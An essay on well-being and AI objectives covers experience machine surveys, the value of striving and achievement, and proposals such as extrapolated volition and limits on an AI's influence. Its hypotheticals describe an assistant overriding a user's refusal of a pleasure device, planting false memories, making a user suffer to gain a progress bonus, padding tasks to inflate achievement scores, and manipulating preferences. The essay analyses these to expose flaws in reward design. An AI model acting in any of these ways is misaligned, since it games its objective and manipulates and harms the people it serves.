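People might refuse Nozick's offer because they prefer the life they already have. Psychologists call this preference status quo bias when it is irrational. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the question. He told students to imagine that their lives so far had been simulated, and asked whether they wanted to leave the machine. One group was told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and another that they would wake up as multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

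The reversal is also biased, because the machine is now the familiar option. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) uses a scenario designed to remove the bias in both directions. A stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose between them for good, and he won't remember choosing. Participants said which would be best for Boris himself.

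*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers studied the subject again in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), surveying American adults instead of students. In one version of the survey, the participant's family and friends have all entered separate machines, so she will lose contact with them whatever she chooses.

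| Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 79 students | 16% |
| Stay in the machine or wake up in prison (De Brigard) | 24 students | 87% |
| Stay in the machine or wake up rich in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 students | 50% |
| Choose for Boris, who was happier in the machine (Weijers) | About 80 students | 55% |
| Choose for Boris, who will be equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 adults recruited online | 10% |
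| Enter a machine that offers a more enjoyable life (Weijers) | 140 American adults | 42% |
| The same, but family and friends have entered their own machines (Weijers) | 101 American adults | 68% |

De Brigard's groups were very small, but a study with a broader sample gave a similar result. When De Brigard told students only that life outside the machine would be nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay in it. Basil Smith asked people of various backgrounds in two countries a comparable question, and 71% chose to stay. Smith put more emphasis on having to start again in reality, which may explain most of the difference.

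### How much can status quo bias explain?

Status quo bias is well established for ordinary decisions. In two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 Americans, Xiao, Lam and colleagues repeated four scenarios from the study that first demonstrated the bias and found strong support for it in three, including choices about investments and college jobs. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still argues that this bias and an aversion to risk may explain why people refuse the experience machine, so their refusal doesn't show that they value reality itself.

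However, the bias accounts for only part of the change in Weijers's results. The share choosing the machine rose by 40 percentage points between Nozick's original question and the story of Boris. Removing distractions from the description accounted for 16 of those points, and asking people to choose for a stranger instead of themselves accounted for another 12. Only the last 12 came from making the machine as familiar to Boris as reality. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce attachment to the familiar, so the bias might explain as much as 24 points.

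Both of De Brigard's groups would have had to give up the only life they had known, yet far more people chose to stay when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. People evidently also care how good the other life would be. Preferring the life one knows isn't always irrational, since leaving it can mean losing everyone in it. The rise from 42% to 68% in Weijers's later survey suggests that many people want to stay in reality largely because the people they love are there.

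Rowland's result is the hardest to explain by status quo bias, because both of the lives offered to Boris are new. But both lives contain the same amount of happiness, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose the real one. Participants also couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, though only one of the 73 who chose reality said in their explanation that it made no difference. The survey is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

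People who choose the experience machine aren't necessarily hedonists. Rowland points out that a person can value reality and still think a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs it. This fits Weijers's exploratory analysis, in which people who had felt depressed in the past week were more likely to choose the machine, although he didn't correct for the large number of traits he examined.

Many people also base their answers on assumptions that the thought experiment rules out. In Weijers's study, 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that contradicted its description, such as a fear that it would break down. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, another study found similar mistakes among 46% of the philosophers who preferred reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did.

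Arrieta and Bolte (2023), in *Red or Blue Pill?*, avoided science fiction by having participants choose for another participant, called Alex. They could give him an item with original notes, which he preferred, or one with fake notes and some extra money. In some cases Alex wouldn't know which he had. The abstract of Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* reports that 42% of participants treated Alex's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22% treated it as entirely dependent on them, and 29% cared about both his beliefs and the truth. So most people seem to think that a person can be worse off without ever noticing, but a sizeable minority disagree.

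None of the surveys in which a majority chose the experience machine offered anything like maximal pleasure. Weijers's machine still gives its users the feeling of striving for goals, facing tough situations and grieving. The people who chose it were accepting a better but simulated life, and many of them might have refused a life of constant bliss.

### Could the people who refuse be wrong?

Some hedonists accept that entering the machine would be better for us. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, argues that Nozick's reasoning depends on an ambiguity in the word "matters". Reality matters to people in that they want it, but it doesn't follow that it makes their lives go better. He imagines a world where tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that nearly everyone wants to smoke for its own sake, even though they get no pleasure from it, and refuses a cure. If strong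 and widespread wants showed what was good for people, smoking would be the only good thing in their lives.

Silverstein also explains why people would refuse the machine even if hedonism were true. Experiences of happiness reinforce the desires that led to them. A child who learns that being deceived ends in misery comes to value the truth, eventually even when it won't make her happy. People who think only about their own pleasure also tend to get less of it, so experience teaches them to care about other things. These habits work well in ordinary life but would lead people to choose wrongly if someone really offered them the machine. A reader of *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* suggests an evolutionary version of this explanation, in which the brain discounts imaginary pleasures because ancestors who lost themselves in daydreams would have fared badly.

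Moral concerns could have the same effect. Some people refuse because they have children to look after, even though Nozick tells them to set this aside. Others may find life in a tank ugly or unworthy of a human being. Silverstein argues that a life can be immoral, ugly and unworthy, yet still go well for the person living it.

These replies show that refusal is weak evidence against hedonism, but they do little to support hedonism itself. Silverstein also claims that happiness is probably the only thing that is good for us, because it shapes all our desires. But the origin of a desire doesn't settle whether its object is worth having. A woman who learned to value friendship because it made her happy may still be right that friendship is good in itself.

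The claim about origins is also too strong. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* describes rats that had always found intensely salty solutions unpleasant. The first time their bodies ran short of salt, they wanted the solution before they had ever enjoyed it. The essay uses this result, along with Berridge's work on wanting and liking, to argue that we desire more than pleasure. That is probably true, but Silverstein could agree and say that people often want things that do them no good.

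Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, thinks the method is circular. What people would choose is evidence about what is good for them only if fulfilling their preferences is what makes their lives go well, and that is one of the theories in dispute. This may be too strict, since any theory of well-being has to start from some judgements about which lives are good. Still, facts about motivation alone could show that an AI maximising pleasure would give people something other than what they want, but not that what they want is better for them.

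### Refusing beforehand and approving afterwards

Suppose an assistant offers its user a device that would keep her in constant pleasure. She refuses, but the assistant has it installed anyway, and from then on she says she is glad. The assistant has done her a terrible wrong if her original judgement counts, but it was right to ignore her if her later judgement counts instead. Carroll's team showed which judgement an AI would follow under various objectives, but their mathematics can't determine which one it should follow.

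The refusal may be poorly informed. Friedman (2015) discusses the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that people cannot imagine some experiences until they have had them, which makes it hard to decide rationally whether to have them. *Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026) adds that a person may have no settled preference about experiences unlike any she has known. Her refusal could still be a good reason not to operate on her, because people have a say over their own brains even when they are mistaken about what they would enjoy.

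Her later approval has a different weakness, since the device helped to produce it. A blog post by thesolarprincess, *You misunderstand wireheading*, applies the same reasoning to brain stimulation that Turner applies to AI. Someone who has never had an electrode in her brain feels no urge to get one, but once she has one, she may want to spend her life attached to it. On this account, we should expect training to produce both her refusal and her approval, whether or not the electrode is good for her. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, notes that people strongly prefer changing the world to changing their values, but that a machine could modify this preference too.

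The problem also affects the theory that a good life is one in which a person's desires are fulfilled. *The Desire Machine* imagines brain surgery that makes someone want everything that actually happens. Nothing frustrates her any more, but she soon has no motivation to do anything. The surgery is a complete success if we judge it by her new desires and a disaster if we judge it by her old ones. But judging by old desires would also condemn most of growing up, since a child who wants to be an astronaut would have to regard losing that ambition as a mistake.

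One compromise is to accept only changes that make a person's desires fit together better. This would rule out surgery that replaced them all at once, but it might also rule out the change from a five-year-old's desires to an adult's. *The Desire Machine* proposes instead that fulfilling a desire benefits a person more when its object is worth wanting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman has ten desires and six are fulfilled, each with a weight of 0.9 for how worthwhile it is. Her total is 5.4. After the surgery all ten of her desires are fulfilled, but they include wanting injustice to continue, and their average weight is 0.4, so her total falls to 4. The surgery makes her worse off, which is the answer most people want, but only because somebody has decided what is worth wanting. A hedonist could give constant pleasure a weight of 1.

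People sometimes trust a later judgement over an earlier one. A teenager who finds string quartets dull may love them at thirty and be glad that a teacher made her listen. An addict may also be glad of a drug she once refused. Both of them changed and both had help, so neither fact can explain why people would trust the music lover's later judgement but not the addict's.

Several other differences give us more reason to trust the music lover. She can point to things in the music that she used to miss, and other listeners can check whether they are there. She probably still enjoys most of what she enjoyed before, so she can compare the old pleasures with the new one. If she went a year without hearing a quartet, she would still think quartets worth hearing, whereas many addicts regret the drug once they are free of it. She also likes the music, while an addict may want the drug without liking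 it. Silverstein's smokers would refuse to give up their cigarettes, but their refusal is not a sign that smoking is good for them.

A perfect pleasure device would pass the last of these tests, because its user really would like it. She could say she approved because it felt wonderful, and a hedonist would accept that as the best possible reason. Comparison would be harder, because if the device left no room for other interests, she could no longer appreciate the friendships and work she was comparing with her bliss.

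The best judge might be someone who had used the device for a while, stopped, and could again enjoy ordinary life. She would have to wait before answering. When the user in the earlier illustration stopped, she expected so much that even a perfect evening produced a prediction error of −65. At the same learning rate, perfect evenings would keep disappointing her for about a week, and during that time she would have a strong reason to want the device back, even if her old life had been better for her.

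## Does pursuing a goal matter apart from reaching it?

Many philosophers think that people gain something from working towards a goal that they would lose if someone handed them the result. Suppose a woman wants to stand on the summit of a mountain, and her AI assistant offers her three ways to get there. She can train for months and climb it, take a helicopter, or fly up asleep and wake with a vivid false memory of having climbed. An assistant that maximised her rating of the day might well choose the false memory, because it would give her a climber's pride without the risk of failure or injury.

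There is a good case that she would lose something by not climbing, although the views that support this claim disagree about what she would lose. Most of these views also imply that reaching the summit matters, and none gives an AI a good reason to make her life harder than necessary.

### When the climb is only a means

On the simplest view, the climb matters only for what it leads to. The helicopter is the best choice if the goal is just to be on the summit, because it is quick and safe. If only pleasure matters, a false memory of the climb may be best, because it gives her the pride without the cold and exhaustion. A hedonist could still recommend climbing if she would enjoy it enough, or if the training would make her happier for years.

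If satisfaction means preference fulfilment, pursuing a goal can matter even if pursuit isn't good in itself. Someone who wants to climb a mountain doesn't get what they want from a helicopter ride to the top, or from a false memory of the climb, even though the memory would make them believe they had climbed it. But this holds only while they want to climb. If an AI assistant persuaded them to care only about the view, the helicopter ride would give them what they want.

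Philosophy Now's *What's the Value of Mountaineering?* argues that pleasure can't explain why the public admires mountaineers, since we don't generally admire people for seeking their own pleasure. This is evidence about what spectators value, and they could admire a mountaineer's courage even if climbing did nothing for her well-being.

### Is difficulty good for people?

The philosopher Gwen Bradford thinks difficulty is essential to what makes climbing a mountain worthwhile. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product needn't be valuable, and standing on top of a mountain has no value in itself. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying a shoelace can be an achievement for someone with one arm. The competence requirement excludes successes by people who don't understand what they are doing,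 but it allows for luck, as in the development of penicillin.

On this definition, taking the helicopter isn't an achievement because it isn't difficult. Creating the false memory might be very difficult, but the achievement would belong to whoever did the brain surgery.

Bradford (2012) argues in *The Value of Achievements* that the value of an achievement's product doesn't account for all the value of achieving it, even when the product is as valuable as a cure for cancer. Bradford thinks difficulty can be valuable, though people usually try to avoid it, because using characteristically human capacities well is good for us. The will is one of these capacities, and difficult tasks demand a lot of it. Doing them competently also exercises reason.

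One objection to valuing difficulty is that washing all your clothes by hand in a basin would be difficult, yet you have no reason to start. Bradford replies that most people have better things to do with their time, including more valuable achievements, and that plenty of them bake bread or brew beer when they could easily buy better. So difficulty is one good among many, and other goods often outweigh it. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that Bradford's account focuses too narrowly on the will, and that an achievement can exercise any of a range of human capacities. On that view, a brilliant climb by an expert who hardly strained would still count fully as an achievement.

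*Games and the Good* is a pair of papers in which Hurka and Tasioulas give rival accounts of why games are worth playing. Hurka's paper includes a simple model of achievement, in which each goal a person achieves is worth 1 unit, plus 1 more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose the climber reaches the summit by way of two camps, and reaching each camp requires achieving two smaller goals, such as learning to use crampons and crossing a glacier. The four smaller goals are worth 1 each, the two camps 3 each and the summit 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would be worth only 7, and reaching the summit in the helicopter would be worth about 1.

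Under the model, if a storm turns her back just below the top, she loses the 7 units for the summit and keeps the other 10. Most of the value comes from what she does on the way, but reaching the summit still matters a great deal.

Hurka offers these numbers only as an illustration. They omit raw physical effort, which is a serious gap for mountaineering, though he is unsure how much such effort adds to a sport's value. He also thinks that if two activities are equally difficult, one that produces something good is better in itself than one that doesn't, so freeing a country from oppression is a greater achievement than winning a chess tournament.

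### Choosing obstacles for the sake of the struggle

A climber who wants to reach a summit may refuse a helicopter ride there, even though it would be the easiest way up. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), explains this by treating mountaineering as a game. He defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The player has a goal that she could describe without mentioning the game, such as standing on a mountain top. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, and she accepts them because they make the activity possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would use the machine if he could.

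Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, distinguishes two reasons for playing games. An achievement player wants to win, either for its own sake or for something that follows from it, such as money. A striving player temporarily takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. For example, Nguyen plays racquetball with his wife, and he could sensibly refuse free lessons offered only to him, because he would win more often but the games would be less fun. He still has to try hard to win during a game, because otherwise there would be no struggle to enjoy.

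Nguyen thinks much of the value of striving is aesthetic. A climber can enjoy the grace of her own movements as a solution to the problem of getting up the rock, and the feeling that her abilities are just enough for the climb. She would miss this experience if she took a helicopter to the top, and a false memory of climbing would give her only the recollection of it.

Hurka (2021), in *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, objects that a novice can have the same feeling as an expert. If an easy climb takes all his strength and skill, his abilities fit the challenge as well as an expert's fit a much harder one. Measured by that fit, he would gain nothing by improving. The objection is especially relevant to an AI that could adjust every task to its user's ability, because it could keep her working at her limit for the rest of her life without her ever getting better at anything.

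Another of Hurka's points counts against treating the feeling of struggle as the main good. Golfers learn routines that make a putt to win a championship feel like any other, and distance runners often distract themselves from their pain. If the experience of struggling were what mattered, a runner would make her race less valuable by distracting herself from the pain.

Nguyen doesn't claim that this experience is the only thing that makes games worthwhile. He notes that easier games can have their own attractions, such as a feeling of power and ease. In the other half of *Games and the Good*, Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play rather than achievement. On that view, a cheerful scramble with friends could be well worth having even if nobody got very far.

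### What is left after success?

A goal gives someone a reason to act only until she reaches it. The better she is at achieving her goals, the sooner she loses each of these reasons. An assistant that could immediately achieve all her goals for her would leave her with nothing to pursue.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described felicity as "a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another", in which getting one thing only prepares the way for the next. Arthur Schopenhauer drew a gloomier conclusion from much the same observation. He thought that wanting something is painful and having nothing left to want is boring, so life swings between pain and boredom like a pendulum.

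In *The Midlife Crisis*, Setiya (2014) thinks Schopenhauer exaggerates the pain. A scientist with an unsolved problem can enjoy making progress, and may calmly prefer having the solution to not having it. But Setiya agrees that there is something self-defeating in how people relate to their projects. A project gives meaning to their days, yet they try to finish it, which removes it from their lives. This is a different problem from hedonic adaptation. Even if the climber's joy at reaching the summit never faded, climbing that mountain could no longer give her a purpose.

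Setiya's solution distinguishes between two kinds of activity. Telic activities, such as climbing a particular mountain or writing an essay, have an end point at which they are complete. Atelic activities, such as going for a walk or spending time with friends, have no such end point, so people can stop doing them but can't finish them. Setiya recommends caring more about atelic activities and treating projects partly as ways of engaging in them. For example, friends can build a matchstick model of a baseball stadium for the sake of spending time together. Similarly, the woman could climb the mountain for the sake of being out climbing. Reaching the summit would then complete one climb, but she could continue the activity she cares about.

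On this view, the helicopter would take away an activity she could have had in full at every moment of the ascent. The view also weakens the claim that people are insatiable, because someone who wants to go walking has what she wants for as long as she is walking. If her main wants were like this, an AI that served her honestly could keep her preferences almost completely fulfilled for decades, although her pleasure would presumably still vary.

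Setiya admits that people need some projects, since friends have to do something together. Some people will also disagree that finishing things is a defect in a life. A woman who has climbed her mountain can look back on it with pleasure for years, and Setiya counts such appreciation as an atelic activity. With the false memory, she could look back in the same way, but on a climb that never happened.

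### When nobody needs to do anything

At twenty, the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realised that he wouldn't, and fell into a depression. Setiya reports that Mill found relief in Wordsworth's poetry, whose pleasures didn't depend on anything needing to be fixed. A very capable AI could put everyone in the situation Mill imagined, and writers have suggested several ways people might still live well.

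Yudkowsky's answer is fun theory, the study of what would make a much better world enjoyable to live in. LessWrong's *Fun theory* describes its purpose as preventing the boredom that greatly enhanced minds might suffer after exhausting every challenge. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky (2009) recommends replacing dull work with better challenges instead of removing work. He argues that people should do interesting things with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they understand, and should grow stronger over time. Their actions should also have lasting consequences, and he says that playing one wonderful video game after another doesn't add up to a life story.

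Yudkowsky also warns that offering people a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even if they refuse the offer. A helicopter waiting at the foot of the mountain could therefore spoil the climb a little. The effect can't be overwhelming, since people still climb mountains that helicopters can reach and still play chess, although computers have been better at it for decades. A medical student might be much more discouraged to know that her AI assistant could already treat every patient better than she ever will.

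Some of his laws are hard to reconcile with what is known about satisfaction. He wants each person's life to keep improving in ways that come as pleasant surprises. But a person who learned how good the surprises usually were would come to expect them, and if happiness is a prediction error, her happiness would then average zero. So fun theory requires that challenge and growth be worth having for some reason other than surprise.

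Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* imagines a more extreme case, a "post-instrumental condition" in which nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose. Most earlier utopias still had problems such as scarcity and illness and just handled them better, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Hammerton's (2024) review, also called *Deep Utopia*, gives some of Bostrom's examples. AI could edit new skills directly into people's brains, and tiny robots could keep them fit while they slept, so the climber couldn't even tell herself that the training was good for her health.

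According to Hammerton, Bostrom is optimistic about such a life for two main reasons. Intense pleasure and experiences of beauty might make up for a lack of purpose, and AI could design engaging tasks for people, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose. Bostrom also suggests that a life can be meaningful because a person loves and appreciates what is good, even if she produces none of it. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against each other. Without that explanation, we can't tell whether the pleasures of deep utopia would make up for what people lost.

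Suits thought that people in utopia would spend their time playing games, and one of his characters builds houses by carpentry although he could order them telepathically. In his account of achievement, Hurka points out that people could also play at medicine, by going through all the procedures doctors use today. But if anyone could cure the patient by pressing a button, the players would miss the extra value of curing someone who would otherwise have stayed ill. Hurka compares this value to that of compassion for real pain, which may be a great good that the best possible world could not contain. He thinks such a world could still be better overall than ours, and it would be cruel to keep people ill so that doctors could feel useful.

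Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) discusses a different objection, from the philosopher Christopher Yorke, that Suits never says what the games of utopia would be like, although they would have to stave off boredom indefinitely. Chess and mountaineering show that people can care deeply about unnecessary challenges, but the people who enjoy them today also have jobs, families and illnesses to deal with.

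The philosopher David Pearce offers a third answer in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). He proposes using biotechnology to abolish suffering and let people move between different degrees of well-being, all better than today's, rather than keeping everyone at a constant maximum of bliss. Good and bad news would still feel different, so people would still have reasons to act.

Suppose a climber would feel 9 out of 10 if she reached the summit, 3 if she failed and 5 if she stayed at home. With an even chance of success, climbing averages 6, so she climbs. Now suppose biotechnology changes every feeling x into 8 + 0.2x. Success becomes 9.8, failure 8.6 and staying at home 9. Climbing averages 9.2, so it is still the better choice, and even failure feels almost as good as success did before.

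However, the difference between climbing and staying at home has shrunk from 1 point to 0.2. Rayo and Becker assume that people can't notice very small differences in happiness, and a climber who couldn't notice differences below 0.3 would no longer care which she did. If they are right, Pearce's plan would require finer discrimination between pleasures or a higher ceiling.

A bigger difficulty is that an AI maximising pleasure would have no lasting reason to preserve the gradients. They are useful while people need to make their own decisions. Once the AI could make every decision for them, raising everyone to a constant 10 would give a higher total. Anyone who still prefers the gradients must think that responding to events and acting on them has value apart from the pleasure.

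### Do people value what they work for?

People generally find effort unpleasant. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies and found that the more mental effort a task demanded, the worse people tended to feel while doing it. But effort can make people value the result more.

Norton, Mochon and Ariely tested this in *The IKEA Effect* (2012). In one experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain storage box or inspected one already assembled, and then bid their own money for it. Those who built the box offered 78 cents on average, and the others offered 48. The builders also liked it more, rating it 3.8 out of 7, compared with 2.5 among the others.

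Another of their experiments tested whether the work was enough by itself. All 39 participants started to assemble a box, but the researchers told half of them to stop with two steps left. Those who finished bid $1.46 on average, while those who had to stop bid $0.59, although they could have completed the box in a moment if they had won it. The extra value seems to have come from completing the task, not just from working on it. This fits Hurka's model, in which the climber who turns back below the summit loses much of the value.

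These are small experiments with cheap boxes, and a higher bid doesn't show that building the box made anyone's life better. A hedonist could say the builders were paying for a feeling of pride. Nobody has tested whether a false memory of building the box would raise the bid by as much. If it did, the experiments would help an AI imitate the benefits of effort, but we still wouldn't know whether the imitation lacked anything.

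### Could an AI supply the struggle?

Even if pursuit matters in itself, an optimiser could give people the feeling of pursuit, or something to struggle against. The value of pursuit may therefore be a weaker argument against a life of constant pleasure than it seems.

A device could give someone the feeling of climbing a mountain by playing her a recording of the whole experience, including the sense of making decisions. Or it could put her on a virtual mountain, where she really has to choose her route and can fail. She achieves nothing in the recording, because nothing depends on what she does. The virtual climb may well be an achievement, since Nguyen counts video games among the games people can strive in, and a hard route is hard whether it is made of rock or software. If she knows the mountain is virtual, it is difficult to say what she loses as a climber, apart from the physical mountain.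 The value of pursuit therefore counts against permanent bliss and the recording, but hardly at all against a good game. People who object to living in a simulation need other reasons, such as the value of truth or of real companions, which earlier debates about the experience machine cover.

An AI that took striving to be what is good for its user could also keep her real struggles going forever, by raising a new obstacle whenever she was about to succeed. Nguyen tells a story that shows what is wrong with this. The ten-year-old son of Nguyen's friend was beating his father at Monopoly and enjoying it so much that whenever his father was about to go bankrupt, the boy gave him money to keep the game going. The boy had missed the point of playing, which depends on players treating victory as worth having. Similarly, a climber who discovered that her AI assistant would always move the summit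 out of reach could hardly go on caring about reaching it.

It would be seriously wrong to manufacture some struggles. Setiya quotes Aristotle's remark that only someone murderous would make enemies of his friends in order to have battles, and adds on Mill's behalf that it would be insane to encourage injustice so that reformers had work to do. By the same reasoning, it would be monstrous for an AI to hide a cure for cancer so that scientists could have the satisfaction of discovering it, because even if their achievement were real, it couldn't justify the deaths.

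Suits's definition suggests a more general limit, because the obstacles in a game are ones that the player accepts. If the woman asks her assistant for a harder route, it is helping her to play, but if it secretly destroys a bridge to make her day more challenging, she is like the farmer who harvests by hand because he has no choice. An AI could try to get around this limit by persuading her to accept any obstacle it chose, so her acceptance is good evidence only if the AI hasn't manipulated her into it.

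Secret help raises a similar problem. Suppose the assistant controls the weather and the rockfall so that the climber is certain to reach the top, and she never finds out. On Bradford's account, the climb might still be an achievement, because it took great effort and competence. Yudkowsky's laws rule out this kind of help, because he wants people to live under stable rules that apply to everyone, without an AI arranging their lives. His view is more convincing in this case, because if she could not have failed, her skill made no difference to whether she reached the summit.

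### Histories with the same total

On most of these views, some of what matters can't be measured by adding up momentary satisfaction. The table gives invented monthly satisfaction scores, out of 10, for three ways the woman's next five months could go.

| History | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She trains, improves and climbs the mountain | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 28 |
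| She flies to the summit, then gradually loses interest | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 28 |
| She stays at home while an implant sets her mood | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 28 |

An assistant that added up the scores would rank the three histories equally. If it gave less weight to later months, it would put her in the helicopter. Someone who thinks a life should improve over time would prefer the first history to the second. Setiya doubts that a good life needs any such pattern, and a contented life of walks and conversation may not have one.

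The first and third histories matter more for the question of pursuit. They contain the same scores in the same order, so no formula that uses only the scores can distinguish them, however it weights the months or rewards improvement. To prefer the first, the assistant would have to value the history as a whole, including what she did and how it led to the result.

Designers might try to capture this by adding a reward for progress or struggle, but an optimiser can exploit those rewards too. Suppose the assistant's score is the total plus twice the rise from the first month to the last. The first history then scores 28 + 2 × (9 − 3) = 40. If the assistant made her miserable in the first month, lowering that month's value from 3 to 0, the total would fall to 25 but the bonus would rise from 12 to 18, giving a score of 43. The assistant would therefore have a reason to make her suffer first.

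Hurka's model of achievement is just as easy to exploit if an AI maximises it. Reaching the summit through two camps and four smaller goals scored 17. If the assistant rearranged the same seven goals into a single chain, so that each was a means to the next, they would score 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28. A chain of fourteen would score 105. The assistant could therefore improve her life, by the model's measure, by adding bureaucratic steps to the climb, such as a form for a permit that she needs to book a licence interview. Hurka suggests giving little value to achievements whose steps are all repetitive in the same way, but the assistant could respond by varying the steps.

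Scoring effort would reward the assistant for hiding the climber's rope or giving her heavier boots. And if the designers relied on her own account of how hard she had worked, the assistant could leave her asleep in the helicopter and still receive the highest score, because she would falsely remember having made the effort.

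## What could an AI aim at instead of satisfaction?

Some alternatives to satisfaction give an AI a different target, while others keep the target and limit how the AI may pursue it. Suppose a man has moved to a new city, knows nobody there and rates his evenings 5 out of 10. If his AI assistant kept up a soothing conversation from when he got home until he fell asleep, he would rate them 8. If it helped him join a choir, his ratings would settle at 7 after some awkward weeks. An assistant that maximised his ratings would keep him talking. Many people would want it to help him find friends instead, but it is hard to write down a goal that would reliably make it do so.

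### What would he want on reflection?

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should aim at people's extrapolated volition, which is what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In his simplest example, someone who wants a diamond picks box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Her extrapolated volition is to have box B. The full proposal covers all of humanity, and the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

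Applied to just the lonely man, extrapolation means asking what he would choose if he could foresee both a year of constant conversation and a year in the choir, and had time to think about them. The assistant would recommend the choir if this better-informed version of him preferred evenings with friends at a satisfaction of 7 to a soothing voice at 8. As with Hibbard's 2014 proposal, the assistant would gain nothing by talking him out of wanting friends, because the target doesn't depend on what he says afterwards. Unlike that proposal, extrapolation also corrects mistakes in what he wants now.

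However, the answer may depend on the order in which he learns things. If he first imagined his old age without friends, he might choose the choir, but if he first recalled how his last friendships ended, he might never warm to the idea. How far the extrapolation goes also matters. A version of him who had thought for a week would probably give advice he could recognise as his own, but one who had thought for a thousand years might want something that horrified him, and he would have only the assistant's word that he would come to agree.

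### Limits on how far an AI may change him

In *Constructive Alignment*, the system still tries to raise its estimate of a person's well-being, but it may use only policies that respect certain limits on how it changes the person. The paper proposes five such limits, which it calls meta-preferences.

Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, which range from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. The lonely man wants comfort tonight, but he also thinks of himself as a good friend and values closeness. Constant conversation with the assistant gives him comfort at the expense of the other two. This limit isn't enough on its own, because the assistant could also end the conflict by making him stop caring about friendship.

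Bounded influence is meant to prevent that. It compares his preferences under the assistant's policy with his preferences under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two in week t, the assistant may use a policy for T weeks only if

Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ in every week,

where B is a total budget for influence and δ is a limit for any one week.

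Suppose his preference for human company is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and would stay there without the assistant. Constant conversation lowers it by 0.02 a week, so its distance from 0.8 is 0.02 after one week, 0.04 after two, 0.06 after three and so on. These distances add up to 0.9 after nine weeks and 1.1 after ten. With a budget of 1, the assistant couldn't plan ten weeks of constant conversation.

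The same budget restricts good influence. If the choir raised his preference for company to 0.9 and it stayed there, the distance would be 0.1 every week, and the total would pass 1 in the eleventh week. The paper presents δ as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it caps the total distance from the baseline, so even a slow and welcome change would eventually reach it. The distance also compares average preferences, so an assistant equally likely to make him a recluse or a socialite could leave the average at 0.8 and use none of its budget.

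Under reflective endorsement, the assistant aims for a period that he would approve of as a whole when he looks back from the end of it. This could justify the awkward first weeks in the choir. But his approval depends on the preferences he has by then, so an assistant that had made him content with its company would meet the standard. The budget for influence has to rule this out too.

The remaining limits concern his beliefs and his options. Under epistemic integrity, the assistant must not increase factual errors that shape what he wants. If he wrongly believes that his colleagues dislike him, it must not agree just to soothe him. Under empowerment under uncertainty, it must keep his options open when it isn't sure what he wants, which counts against an arrangement that lets his social life decline.

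The paper leaves the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline for others to choose, and these choices largely determine what the assistant does. It also concedes that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when a person is already heading for harm, as in addiction. The lonely man may be such a case. If he would become more withdrawn every month without help, a rule that keeps him near the baseline keeps him isolated. For teaching, the paper suggests comparing the system with a human tutor. For the lonely man, the right comparison might be a good friend, but someone would still have to decide what a good friend would do.

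### Protecting his options

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI should protect people's agency as a separate goal. They define a person as having agency if he will have several worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and the means to achieve them.

In the formal version, f(g) is the value of a goal g to a person's long-term well-being, taking into account his ability to achieve it. The AI scores an action by adding up the values his goals will have afterwards, but multiplies the value of any goal whose value has fallen by a factor ζ. It then adds this score to the ordinary reward and picks the action with the highest total. The factor ζ penalises losses so that a large gain in one goal can't easily make up for the loss of another.

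The table applies this to the lonely man with invented values and ζ set to 0.

| | Friends | Work | Assistant's company | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Join the choir | 8 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Constant conversation | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 12 |
| Constant conversation, with no chance of friends left | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

If the ordinary reward is his evening rating, the choir scores 7 + 14 = 21. Constant conversation scores 8 + 15 = 23 without the penalty but only 8 + 12 = 20 with it, so the penalty makes the assistant choose the choir. The penalty fails in the last row because a goal that has lost all its value contributes zero, and multiplying zero by ζ still gives zero. An assistant that completely destroyed his chances of friendship would therefore avoid the penalty and score 23. Subtracting an amount in proportion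 to each loss would fix this.

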